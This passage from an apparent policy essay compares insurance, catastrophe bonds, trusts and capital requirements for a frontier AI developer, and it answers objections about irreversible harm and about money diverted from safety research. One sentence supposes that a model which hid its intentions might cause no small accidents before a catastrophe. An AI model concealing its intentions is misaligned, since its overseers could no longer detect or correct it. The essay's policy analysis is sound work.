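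The last column leaves out what D's remaining assets could pay. Combining the $2 billion policy, $5 billion of bonds, the second nuclear layer and the trust would leave about $7 billion unpaid. Only the trust could be set up soon. Friedman puts the damage from Hurricane Katrina at $125 billion, and an accident that costly would leave more than $80 billion unpaid. The government could cover part of the rest, as it does for terrorism insurance, where American law caps total payments at $100 billion a year. Taxpayers would then bear part of D's risk, and D would have less reason to reduce it unless it paid for the cover.

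### The case against any capital rule

Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that insurance, bonds and capital requirements assume a company can pay for harm afterwards, which is impossible after a catastrophe. It instead proposes licensing, independent testing before release and legal authority to halt work regardless of any take-or-pay contract.

This argument is right about the worst outcomes. If a regulator had to choose between the power to stop a dangerous model and a fund for its victims, it should choose the power to stop the model, but it can have both. The essay itself proposes that licences require insurance and compensation funds scaled to plausible harms, and nuclear operators need both a licence and insurance. Many accidents would also fall well short of extinction and leave people needing compensation for medical bills or ruined businesses.

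Capital can also indirectly help prevent irreversible harm. Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages after near misses, set high enough to make the developer pay for the catastrophe it nearly caused. Such an award would deter D only if D could pay it. He also argues that the precautions against ordinary accidents, such as containment and protection against theft, are largely the same ones that reduce extreme risks. It is uncertain how far this holds, because a model that hid its intentions might not cause any small accidents before a catastrophe.

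The second objection is that the money would do more good in safety research than in a bank account. Bankers answer a similar objection by saying that capital is not idle, because banks lend it out. That answer fails for D under full deduction, where only cash, chips and similar assets count toward capital. Every dollar D spends on research, including safety research, reduces its capital by a dollar.

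Even so, D gives up the yearly cost of holding the funds, not the whole sum. Under the strictest rule in the comparison, that cost is about $3.9 billion a year at the assumed rates of return. AI Frontiers puts frontier developers' current spending on safety research and compliance at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so the cost could be several times a developer's whole safety budget. The objection has force if D would otherwise spend the money on safety. Trout gives a reason to doubt that it would, since a developer bears the full cost of its safety research while its rivals share the benefit.

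A regulator could let D count approved safety spending towards the requirement, but D would then have a reason to describe ordinary training as safety work. Money spent on research also can't be used to pay victims. Trout's mutual would handle this trade-off better, since its members could fund research together from their premiums and would all pay less if accidents became rarer.
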